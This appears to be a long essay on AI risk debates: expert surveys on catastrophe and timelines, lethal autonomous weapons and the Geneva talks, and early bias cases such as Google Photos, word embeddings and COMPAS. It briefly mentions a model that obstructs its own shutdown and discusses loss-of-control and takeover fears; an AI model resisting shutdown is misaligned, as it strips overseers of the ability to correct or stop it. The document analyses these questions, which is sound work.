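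Dietterich and Horvitz named the problem of AI systems taking commands too literally after the Sorcerer's Apprentice. For example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and it drives at 125 miles an hour. They regarded many stories about runaway superintelligence as variations on this problem, so they agreed with Bostrom about one way AI could go wrong, but disagreed with him about how soon and how badly it might. They also noted that a system need not be very intelligent to be dangerous if people let it run weapons or financial markets without careful supervision.

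Researchers' priorities were similar a few years later. In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked 524 of them which issues companies and governments should manage carefully over the next ten years (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). They ranked bias in criminal justice, the safety of autonomous vehicles, failures of critical systems, privacy and mass surveillance highest. They gave less weight than the American public did to making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". More evidence about superintelligence would not necessarily change this ranking, because a person can take a distant danger seriously and still give priority to people at risk today. The stronger complaint, that talk of distant risks draws attention away from present harms, later helped to divide AI safety from AI ethics.

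### The cost of alarm

Sabine Hauert, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, objected mainly to the publicity. She was one of four researchers who contributed to *Robotics* (2015), a comment in *Nature* that May, and she published a longer version on a website she had co-founded (Robohub (2015)). She described an article titled "Hunting as a pack", about her simulations of cancer-treating nanoparticles. The article was good, but a colleague immediately wrote to her, worried that it would remind readers of nanobots taking over the world.

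Hauert feared that hyped headlines would make people fear for their jobs and lead policymakers to consider laws against technology that did not exist. Many experts responded by withdrawing from public discussion. She wanted them to talk to the public, with training and professional help, and suggested that every funding agency give 0.1 percent of its money to a shared effort. Her evidence was anecdotal, so it is hard to say how much harm the coverage had done.

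A related complaint was that pessimists forget the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell called this nonsense, arguing that an engineer who studies meltdowns at nuclear power stations has not forgotten that the stations produce electricity.

### Two polls and two headlines

Experts had disagreed about machine takeover long before deep learning. In 1972 Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered his question about the risk considered it negligible, and most of the others considered it substantial. Müller and Bostrom (2016) recall this poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* before presenting their own, which Bostrom used in *Superintelligence*.

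In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about 550 people when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. On average, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result for humanity at 31 percent, including 18 percent for an existential catastrophe.

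About two thirds of the replies to Müller and Bostrom's survey came from people who had attended conferences that one of the two had organised. Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence put the chance of catastrophe at 24 percent. The most-cited AI researchers put it at 8 percent, but only 29 of the 100 invited replied. Their median date for an even chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050.

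Etzioni thought such polls had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 the AAAI asked its fellows, on his behalf, when we will achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) reports that 80 of the 193 fellows replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent more than 25 years and 25 percent never. Etzioni treated 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and reported in September that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

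Etzioni's poll had not asked about threats. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's reasoning implied that Russell was unconcerned. Dafoe and Russell observed that the same figures would have supported the headline that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

The two polls hardly conflict. The most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's poll gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2050, and a 50% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years. Someone who held both views in 2016 would also have chosen "more than 25 years". The Future of Humanity Institute reported that Dafoe and Russell's detailed comparison found the results similar, though Bostrom was the institute's director and Dafoe was an associate.

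Dafoe and Russell also overstated the evidence. They wrote that more than half of the most-cited researchers saw at least a 15 percent chance of a bad outcome, but their figure combines "on balance bad" with existential catastrophe, and the group had only 29 people.

Etzioni replied on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He still disagreed about many details of the argument. The dispute over the polls had mostly been about what the questions meant.

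### Changing the question

Grace and colleagues ran a larger survey in May and June 2016. They wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 people replied, a rate of 21 percent. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, all of which were already worried about AI, funded the survey. The researchers left the subject out of the invitation to avoid attracting people with strong opinions. Those who replied had fewer citations on average than those who didn't, but citation counts did not predict their forecasts.

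The survey asked some respondents when unaided machines would "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast gave an even chance within 45 years. It asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their forecast gave an even chance within 122 years. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two answers should be close. A newspaper could therefore have reported either that machines would surpass people by 2061 or that some human jobs were safe until 2138.

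In the 2023 round of the survey, forecasts depended heavily on how the question was asked (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Some researchers estimated how many years it would take for machines to have a 50 percent chance of doing every task, and their combined forecast was 17 years. Others estimated the probability by fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, and their combined forecast reached 50 percent at 34 years. Grace and colleagues did not know which form was more accurate and averaged the two.

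In a separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found that opinion had barely changed since 2016. The even-chance date was 2060, compared with 2058 when they applied the same statistical method to the 2016 answers. Among 49 people who had also taken part in 2016, the date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, although the shift could be due to chance in so small a sample. After 2022, the forecast dates quickly became earlier. The latest round of the original series took place in December 2024 and was published in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

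| Year asked | Reported by | People in the analysis | Even chance that machines outdo people at all tasks | Median chance of the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | 352 | 2061 | 5 percent |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 296 | 2060 | 2 percent |
| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | 2,778 | 2047 | 5 percent |
| 2024 | Portfolio | 1,580 | 2042 | 10 percent |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The 2019 survey asked about more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks, which is an easier target. In 2016 and 2019 the worst outcome was "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example, while the 10 percent figure for 2024 covers extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average answer in 2024 was higher, at 18.3 percent, because a minority gave very high figures. Only 10 percent of those invited that year replied, and researchers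 at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented.

The share of surveyed researchers who wanted society to give more priority to minimizing the risks of AI rose from 48 percent in 2016, when 12 percent wanted less, to 68 percent in 2019, although forecasts of disaster had not risen. Zhang and colleagues defined AI safety broadly, which may explain some of the increase. The increase is also consistent with the concern about nearer dangers, since making cars safer is a good reason to fund safety research.

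### What changed after 2022

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had signed the mild letter of 2015, but in 2023 they became prominent advocates of the stronger warning. Hinton left Google that May to speak freely, and said he no longer believed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away. The same month, both signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio had expected such AI in "decades or centuries" but now thought it might take only a few years, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

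The same month, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 and 2017 papers on accidents and human preferences, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control "in the very near term" (Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that LeCun considers the probability of an existential catastrophe effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 percent. Ng said in 2023 that he could not see how AI would lead to human extinction. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) places the doubters alongside people who reject other scientific findings. The comparison is unfair to LeCun and Ng, because findings in fields such as climate science are supported by measurements, while nobody has measured the chance of an AI catastrophe.

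Of all the objections to the alarm, progress most weakened the claim that it was too early to worry. In eight years, researchers' forecast for machines that outdo people at everything fell from 45 years away to 18. Dubhashi and Lappin had described learning without labels and general ability as open challenges, and language models have since learned from unlabelled text and handled many kinds of task. Their warning against simple extrapolation still holds. In a small Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, described in Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52 percent thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, although 22 percent thought AGI already existed.

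LeCun's claim about the will to dominate has hardly been tested, since a model that obstructs its shutdown to finish a set of problems shows no such will. Etzioni was right to separate intelligence from autonomy, but companies now sell systems that act on their own for hours, and Bengio worries most about this ability to act.

Critics were still making Hauert's complaint about publicity years after the coverage that prompted it. Asterisk's *Why Worry?* describes a backlash to the warnings of 2023, in which critics suspected hype and asked why they should trust people whose careers depend on building AI or protecting others from it. The Forecasting Research Institute tries to make such claims easier to check by collecting specific predictions from experts, experienced forecasters and the public, then scoring them over time. An earlier tournament it ran put the chance of human extinction from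 AI this century near 3 percent. In spring 2026 it asked about a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. A Bloomberg article about this work, published in Greek as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, concluded that AI will "probably not" kill everyone, but that the odds remain worryingly high.

The case for putting nearer dangers first still largely holds, because it depends on people's values as well as on forecasts. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* covers a 2026 study led by MIT researchers, in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study counted a loss of 100 billion dollars as a catastrophe, so this result is weak evidence about extinction. When the experts named their three greatest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8 percent, followed by the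 concentration of power and disinformation.

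## Should machines be allowed to choose whom to kill?

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks human targets without a person deciding on each attack. Automatic weapons are much older than deep learning. A landmine explodes under whoever steps on it, soldier or farmer, and by the 1980s warships carried guns that could shoot down incoming missiles on their own. Those guns only had to detect something small and fast coming towards the ship. But a machine has to interpret camera images to pick out a fighter in a street. Computers did this badly before 2012, and deep learning made it look feasible.

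### Russell's warning

In May 2015, Stuart Russell urged his profession to take a position on lethal autonomous weapons. He was writing in *Robotics*, a comment in *Nature* to which Sabine Hauert also contributed. He defined autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets without human intervention, and called them lethal when the targets include people. The definition covers an armed quadcopter that searches a city for enemy fighters, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, for which people make all the targeting decisions.

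Russell expected such weapons to be feasible within years. He wrote that existing components could already handle perception, navigation, mapping and tactical decisions, and that engineers only had to combine them. For example, self-driving car technology and the tactical skill of DeepMind's Atari program could together support search-and-destroy missions in cities. He also cited two programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Fast Lightweight Autonomy was meant to let tiny rotorcraft fly unaided at high speed through cities and inside buildings. Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) was developing teams of aircraft to carry out every step of a strike when jamming cut them off from a human commander.

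DARPA described CODE differently, as drones working together under one human mission commander. The programme was therefore evidence that engineers were building the parts, but not that anyone had decided to remove the person. Russell also made combining the parts sound easy. Self-driving cars took far longer than their makers had promised, largely because their parts were hard to combine. A weapon does not need to be as reliable as a taxi, though, because an army that sends out a hundred cheap drones can accept many failures.

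Russell was most concerned about where the technology would end up. He thought physics would limit these weapons more than any weakness in their software. A smaller drone has a shorter range but is harder to hit, and it needs perhaps one gram of explosive to pierce a skull. He expected armies to deploy millions of such drones, leaving people defenceless. Better software would make this outcome worse, so his argument did not depend on the machines making mistakes.

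### The letter of July 2015

The research agenda that accompanied the open letter of January 2015 only listed weapons among its questions. Six months later, Russell and Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, called for a ban in a new letter, which they presented on 28 July at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. The press release, Robohub's *World's leading AI and Robotics researchers join forces to call for ban* (2015), described the letter as an appeal to the United Nations, where governments had discussed the subject in April.

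In *Open letter on AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers among the first signatories, including 14 current and past presidents of professional societies. *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (Stop Killer Robots, 2015) reports that 3,037 researchers had signed by January 2016. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Noam Chomsky also signed, as did Demis Hassabis and 21 of his colleagues at DeepMind, which had reportedly asked for limits on military use when Google bought it.

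The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) repeats several of Russell's sentences from *Nature* almost word for word. The signatories' main argument was that autonomous weapons would be cheap. Unlike nuclear weapons, they require no scarce materials, so every major military power could mass-produce them, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The signatories expected terrorists, dictators and warlords to eventually buy them on the black market, and thought they would suit assassinations and the killing of a particular ethnic group. The signatories also feared that such weapons would tarnish their field and provoke a public backlash, a concern much like the one researchers had discussed at the NIPS banquet in 2014.

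The signatories asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" exempted defences such as the guns that protect ships, although the same drone can be used for defence or attack. "Meaningful human control" had no agreed definition. The signatories did not object to military AI in general, and suggested that it could make battlefields safer for civilians.

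### One attack under the laws of war

Russell listed three conditions that the laws of war place on an attack: military necessity, distinction between fighters and civilians, and proportionality. He thought these judgements were difficult or impossible for the AI systems of the time. The difficulty would arise if, for example, a mortar crew were firing from the edge of a town and the opposing army sent a drone to search the area and attack anyone its software labelled as a fighter.

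Necessity means that the attack has to serve a legitimate military purpose, such as stopping the mortar. If the crew has run out of shells and is surrendering, killing its members serves no such purpose and is a crime. The drone would have to recognise the surrender, which is hard from the air and harder if a crew member is too badly wounded to raise his hands.

Distinction is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the software correctly labels 95 percent of fighters and wrongly labels 2 percent of civilians as fighters. If the area contains F fighters and C civilians, the share of civilians among the people it selects is

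0.02 · C / (0.02 · C + 0.95 · F)

With 20 fighters and 1,000 civilians in the area, the drone selects about 19 fighters and 20 civilians, so more than half of its targets are civilians. On a stretch of the front where 20 fighters and only 10 civilians remain, about 1 percent of its targets are civilians. The same program could therefore be acceptable in one place and indiscriminate in another. The two error rates come from tests and may be much higher in an unfamiliar town or against an enemy who has studied how to fool the network.

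Proportionality forbids an attack if the harm it can be expected to cause civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose the drone has identified the crew correctly, but a family is sheltering in the next building. An engineer could tell it to attack whenever

V > λ · h

where V is the military advantage, h is the expected number of civilian deaths and λ is the weight given to each death. The law does not supply a value for λ. V depends on the wider battle, including whether the mortar is about to hit a crowded road or has fired its last shell, and the drone sees little of that.

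Supporters of these weapons can reply that a commander makes such judgements before launch, as she does with artillery, and that the machine only has to stay within the limits she sets. This is reasonable if the drone attacks within minutes in a place she has just observed, but if it searches the town for six hours, people will have moved and her judgement will be out of date. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The Red Cross similarly contrasted these weapons with a bullet, which follows a predictable path (Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026)).

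### For and against a ban

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had long argued that robots might eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain, and it feels neither panic nor a wish for revenge. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Arkin did not think the machines were ready, but he preferred a moratorium to a ban because a ban would also rule out machines that did better than people.

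Even governments worried about these weapons accept part of this argument. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a resolution that warns of an arms race, recognises that new technologies could help protect civilians in certain circumstances. But Arkin compared real soldiers with a robot that did not yet exist. Outsiders still have little evidence to test his claim, because public information often does not reveal how far people were involved in a particular attack. He also assumed that the robot's owner wants to spare civilians, but an owner who wants to massacre them would have a force that never refuses an order.

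Opponents also argue that letting a machine choose whom to kill violates human dignity, however accurate it is. Russell gave the example of a weapon told to kill anyone showing "threatening behaviour". This argument may also rule out ordinary artillery, since soldiers who fire a shell at a point on a map give their victims no more consideration. But somebody chose to shell that place and can answer for it, while nobody chose the particular person the autonomous weapon selected.

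The concern that autonomous weapons would lower the barrier to war is a weaker argument against autonomy itself. Leaders may start wars more readily if they don't have to risk their own soldiers, but remotely piloted drones already protect soldiers in this way. The letter's signatories acknowledged that fewer casualties for the weapons' owner would also be a benefit.

Cheap mass killing depends much more directly on autonomy. A thousand remotely piloted drones need roughly a thousand pilots, whereas one person could release a thousand autonomous ones. This seems to be the best argument for a ban, but the main difficulty with a ban is that terrorists and warlords do not sign treaties. The signatories compared autonomous weapons to chemical and biological weapons, which scientists had helped to outlaw. A treaty can discourage states and companies from mass-producing a weapon, which would make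 it harder for small groups to buy. The comparison is less helpful for drones, because ordinary companies sell most of the parts.

States that develop these weapons have usually argued that existing law is enough. Russell reported in 2015 that the United States, Britain and Israel considered a treaty unnecessary because they already reviewed new weapons themselves. Russia took a similar position in September 2026. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate saw no convincing case for further restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to keep control. Austria replied that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. Austria had the better argument, because other states cannot check the result when a state privately reviews its own secret software.

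A treaty would also be hard to verify. Whether a drone waits for human approval may depend on a few lines of code, which its owner can change after the inspectors leave. A ban might still be useful. The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, one of the letter's precedents, has no inspectors, but it was probably easier to accept because few armies thought they needed those weapons, whereas many now want autonomous drones.

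### "Meaningful human control"

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Two years later, Russell reported that almost every state in the UN talks agreed such control was necessary, but that "meaningful" still had no definition.

Under a strict reading of human control, a person examines each target and approves the attack, with enough time and information to refuse. A looser reading allows a person to send the weapon to a limited area for a limited time, as long as they can call it back. Even individual approval may give a person only formal control, like that of the driver in the Florida crash of 2016, whose car was on Autopilot. An operator who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 180 an hour, but she will mostly be trusting the software.

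States had practical reasons to leave the phrase vague. A strict definition could outlaw missile defences that have to react faster than a person can, and would rule out drones that continue an attack after jamming breaks the radio link. A loose one would allow much of what the researchers wanted to prohibit. The Pentagon had adopted its own wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment", in 2012. Leaving the phrase undefined let people with different aims support the same text, as the mild letter of January 2015 had.

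The negotiators changed the wording several times without resolving this. In September 2025 they were debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. In early 2026 one delegation still wanted to prohibit systems that allowed neither that nor meaningful human control, according to the group's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. In September 2026 the chair of the talks summarised the final wording as a requirement for control and human judgement, with some detail on how people exercise them. Russia could accept this text and still insist that each state should choose the specific methods.

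### The talks in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. They first discussed autonomous weapons in May 2014, more than a year before the researchers' letter, and later set up a formal group of government experts. In 2023 they asked the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations (2025)), which meant writing possible rules without deciding whether they would be binding.

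The experts met for 30 days over the next three years. Their December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Their final report, adopted in September 2026, also covers the laws of war, ways to reduce risks, and responsibility for what the weapons do. Austria accepted the report but complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

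Political support for negotiations had grown in the meantime. During one week of talks in March 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The UN General Assembly had passed resolutions on these weapons every year since 2023. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a new one calling for negotiations, and only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026)). The vote was in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. Such resolutions are not binding.

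The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on a treaty. Farge reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) that around 100 countries backed binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings, and delegates argued over a few words until after 4 a.m. on Saturday. Ukraine, which is fighting a war in which drones are widely used, was among the states that supported or would accept a new protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

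The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the path to a binding treaty was "still open". Max Tegmark complained that states had merely agreed to talk for a 14th year. Both descriptions are accurate. The experts may now draft an instrument, which they could not do before, but the states that blocked a binding mandate in 2026 can also block a binding treaty in 2028.

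Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as governments did when they banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties. A similar ban on autonomous weapons might stigmatise them and restrict sales, but it would not directly bind the countries doing most to develop them.

### From jamming to autonomy

By 2026 these weapons were no longer hypothetical, though accounts differ on how common they are. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) states that countries already use weapons that can select and attack targets. But the Associated Press attributes to activists the claim that drones have struck independently, and only in a few cases. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, links the calls for a treaty to growing use in Ukraine, the Middle East and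 African civil wars.

Some of the confusion comes from weapons that are only partly autonomous. In Ukraine, some drones let a pilot choose a target on the screen and then steer themselves through the last part of the flight, so they can still hit it if jamming breaks the link. Russell's definition excludes such a drone because a person chose the target. But the drone already has a camera and object-tracking software, and it can finish an attack alone. Letting it choose its own target would mainly take another software change, and jamming gives both sides a reason to make it.

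### What the researchers' campaign changed

The researchers made autonomous weapons harder for diplomats to dismiss as science fiction. Russell and Heather Roff addressed the governments' meeting in April 2015, and the letter then showed that heads of the field's societies thought the weapons feasible. The researchers did not start the diplomatic process or invent its central definition, since the Pentagon had already described autonomous weapons in 2012 as those that select and engage targets without further human intervention. Any effect on the armies concerned is harder to find. The signatories had warned that an arms race was "virtually inevitable" if one major power pushed ahead, and by 2026 several had pushed ahead.

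Their influence on companies is easier to see, although it did not last everywhere. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons or other technologies mainly intended to injure people. The employees were objecting to a particular contract, so the 2015 letter was only partly responsible, but it had helped make refusing such work respectable for engineers. In February 2025 Google dropped the promise. Hassabis, who had signed the letter, co-wrote the announcement, citing global competition in AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development.

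Anthropic took the opposite course a year later. While negotiating a $200 million contract, it refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission for "any lawful purpose" (TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*) and argued that a private company should not constrain military action. In February 2026 the government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), Anthropic was the first American company to publicly receive this label under a law meant to protect military systems from foreign sabotage.

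Anthropic sued, and in August a federal judge in California called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had punished a critic. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a separate designation under a different rule (Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised work, though they did not question the company's intentions. The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

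The two restrictions were also narrower than the publicity suggested. In March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* relayed a report that the military was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran. Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons is that today's models are too unreliable to make lethal decisions safely. More reliable models would resolve that objection but not Russell's from 2015, because the swarms he feared would become more dangerous as their software improved.

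## What harm were learned systems already doing?

The weapons Russell described in 2015 mostly did not exist yet, but companies and courts were already using software to label photographs, rank search results and estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. Critics objected that some of these programs treated groups of people unequally, and that often nobody could explain why a program had reached a decision. By the end of 2016, researchers and journalists had published evidence for both complaints.

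### Google Photos

On 28 June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer, noticed that Google Photos had begun to sort his pictures by what they showed. WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015) recounts that the software correctly recognised his brother's graduation but labelled photographs of Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas".

Google apologised, and its executive Yonatan Zunger promised longer-term work on the words the app should be careful about in photographs of people and on its recognition of dark-skinned faces, according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*. The app had also tagged dogs as horses that May, so it was confusing species more generally, but mislabelling dogs did not repeat an old racist insult.

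Alciné wanted to know what kinds of pictures Google had used in training. The mix of pictures matters because training reduces a network's average error, and a small group contributes little to the average. Suppose 5 percent of the test photographs show dark-skinned people, and a program gets 20 percent of those wrong but only 1 percent of the rest. Its overall error is 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 1, or just under 2 percent, which looks excellent. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured a similar gap in three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men.

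Google evidently found it easier to block a word than to improve the network's recognition. Eight years later, Google and Apple still feared repeating the mistake, despite big advances in computer vision, according to The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023). Blocking the word protects users from the insult, but it doesn't show that the network has become better at recognising them.

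### Stereotypes in word embeddings

A word embedding gives each word a list of numbers, called a vector, so that a program can do arithmetic with meanings. A training procedure sets the numbers from the company that words keep in a large body of text, and words used in similar contexts end up close together. The differences between vectors also carry meaning. In a good embedding,

man − woman ≈ king − queen

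so a program can work out that man is to king as woman is to queen. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied a popular embedding trained on Google News, with 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases. The same arithmetic that produced "queen" also gave the answer in their title.

To find out how common such answers were, they searched for pairs of words whose difference pointed in nearly the same direction as the difference between "she" and "he". Ten American crowd workers judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least half of the workers considered 72 pairs appropriate, such as "sister" and "brother", and at least half saw a gender stereotype in 29 pairs (19 percent), such as "nurse" and "surgeon". Among occupations, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were closest to "she", while "maestro", "skipper" and "protege"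 were closest to "he". A second embedding, trained on web text by another method, ranked the occupations in much the same way.

In a hypothetical example from Bolukbasi and colleagues, two students' web pages are identical except for the names, John and Mary. If a search engine uses an embedding that places "computer programmer" closer to male names, a search for a computer science student ranks John's page higher. They did not show that any search engine had done this, but the harm was a reasonable inference from their evidence about a component that many programs shared.

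Their correction starts by finding the direction g that best captures the difference between ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son". For every word that ought to be neutral, a program then computes

w′ = w − (w · g) g

where w is the word's vector and w · g measures how far it leans towards one gender. After rescaling, "nurse" is exactly as close to "she" as to "he". The share of stereotyped pairs fell from 19 to 6 percent, and the embedding did about as well as before on standard tests of word meaning.

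The famous analogies make the bias look somewhat worse than it was. The standard procedure for solving an analogy cannot return a word from the question, so it cannot answer that man is to doctor as woman is to doctor. Bolukbasi and colleagues explained this in an appendix, and their measurements of single occupations do not depend on that restriction. The correction was also weaker than it looked. In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg took 1,000 words that had leaned strongly towards one gender or the other before the correction. They found that a program could still sort more than 90 percent of them into their original groups afterwards, because words with the same stereotype remained close to one another.

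A shallow network produced the Google News embedding, but deep language systems often took such vectors as input and could reproduce the stereotypes in them. Some people objected that an embedding merely reflects society, and that society should be corrected instead. Bolukbasi and colleagues agreed that the bias began in society, but argued that software should at least not amplify it.

### The COMPAS risk score

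In May 2016 ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, accused COMPAS, a program used in criminal courts, of bias against Black defendants. COMPAS scored each defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 counted as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Judges and probation officers in several states used such scores, and Broward County in Florida used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

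COMPAS was a conventional statistical tool, not a deep learning system, and it predated AlexNet by many years. It calculated a score from a questionnaire and other information about the defendant. It still shaped the debate because the stakes were easy to understand, the company kept the formula secret, and ProPublica published its data for others to analyse. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) credits the ProPublica investigation with helping to propel research on algorithmic fairness. A month after the investigation appeared, Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research cited it together with Google Photos in her criticism of the field's priorities.

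ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The journalists obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to public records by name and date of birth, and estimated from a sample that just under 4 percent of the matches were wrong. Anyone charged with a new crime within two years counted as a reoffender, excluding traffic tickets and similar minor offenses. They calculated error rates for the 7,214 people they could follow for long enough, treating medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending.

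| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51 percent | 39 percent |
| Did not reoffend, but had a medium or high score | 45 percent | 23 percent |
| Reoffended, but had a low score | 28 percent | 48 percent |
| Share of those with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63 percent | 59 percent |

ProPublica emphasised the middle rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged, and three times as likely when the journalists counted only high scores as predictions. The journalists also reported that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with similar ages, criminal records and later behaviour.

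Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected the accusation and relied on the kind of comparison in the last row. In both groups, about six in ten people with a medium or high score went on to reoffend, so such a score meant roughly the same thing regardless of race. If a score of 7 meant a 60 percent risk for defendants of one race and a 45 percent risk for those of another, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat defendants with the same score differently because of their race.

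### Why both sides could be right

Within months, two groups of researchers showed independently that no adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied everyone. The plainest version is an equation from Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the share of a group that reoffends.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people flagged as risky among those who do not reoffend.
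- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people rated low among those who do reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

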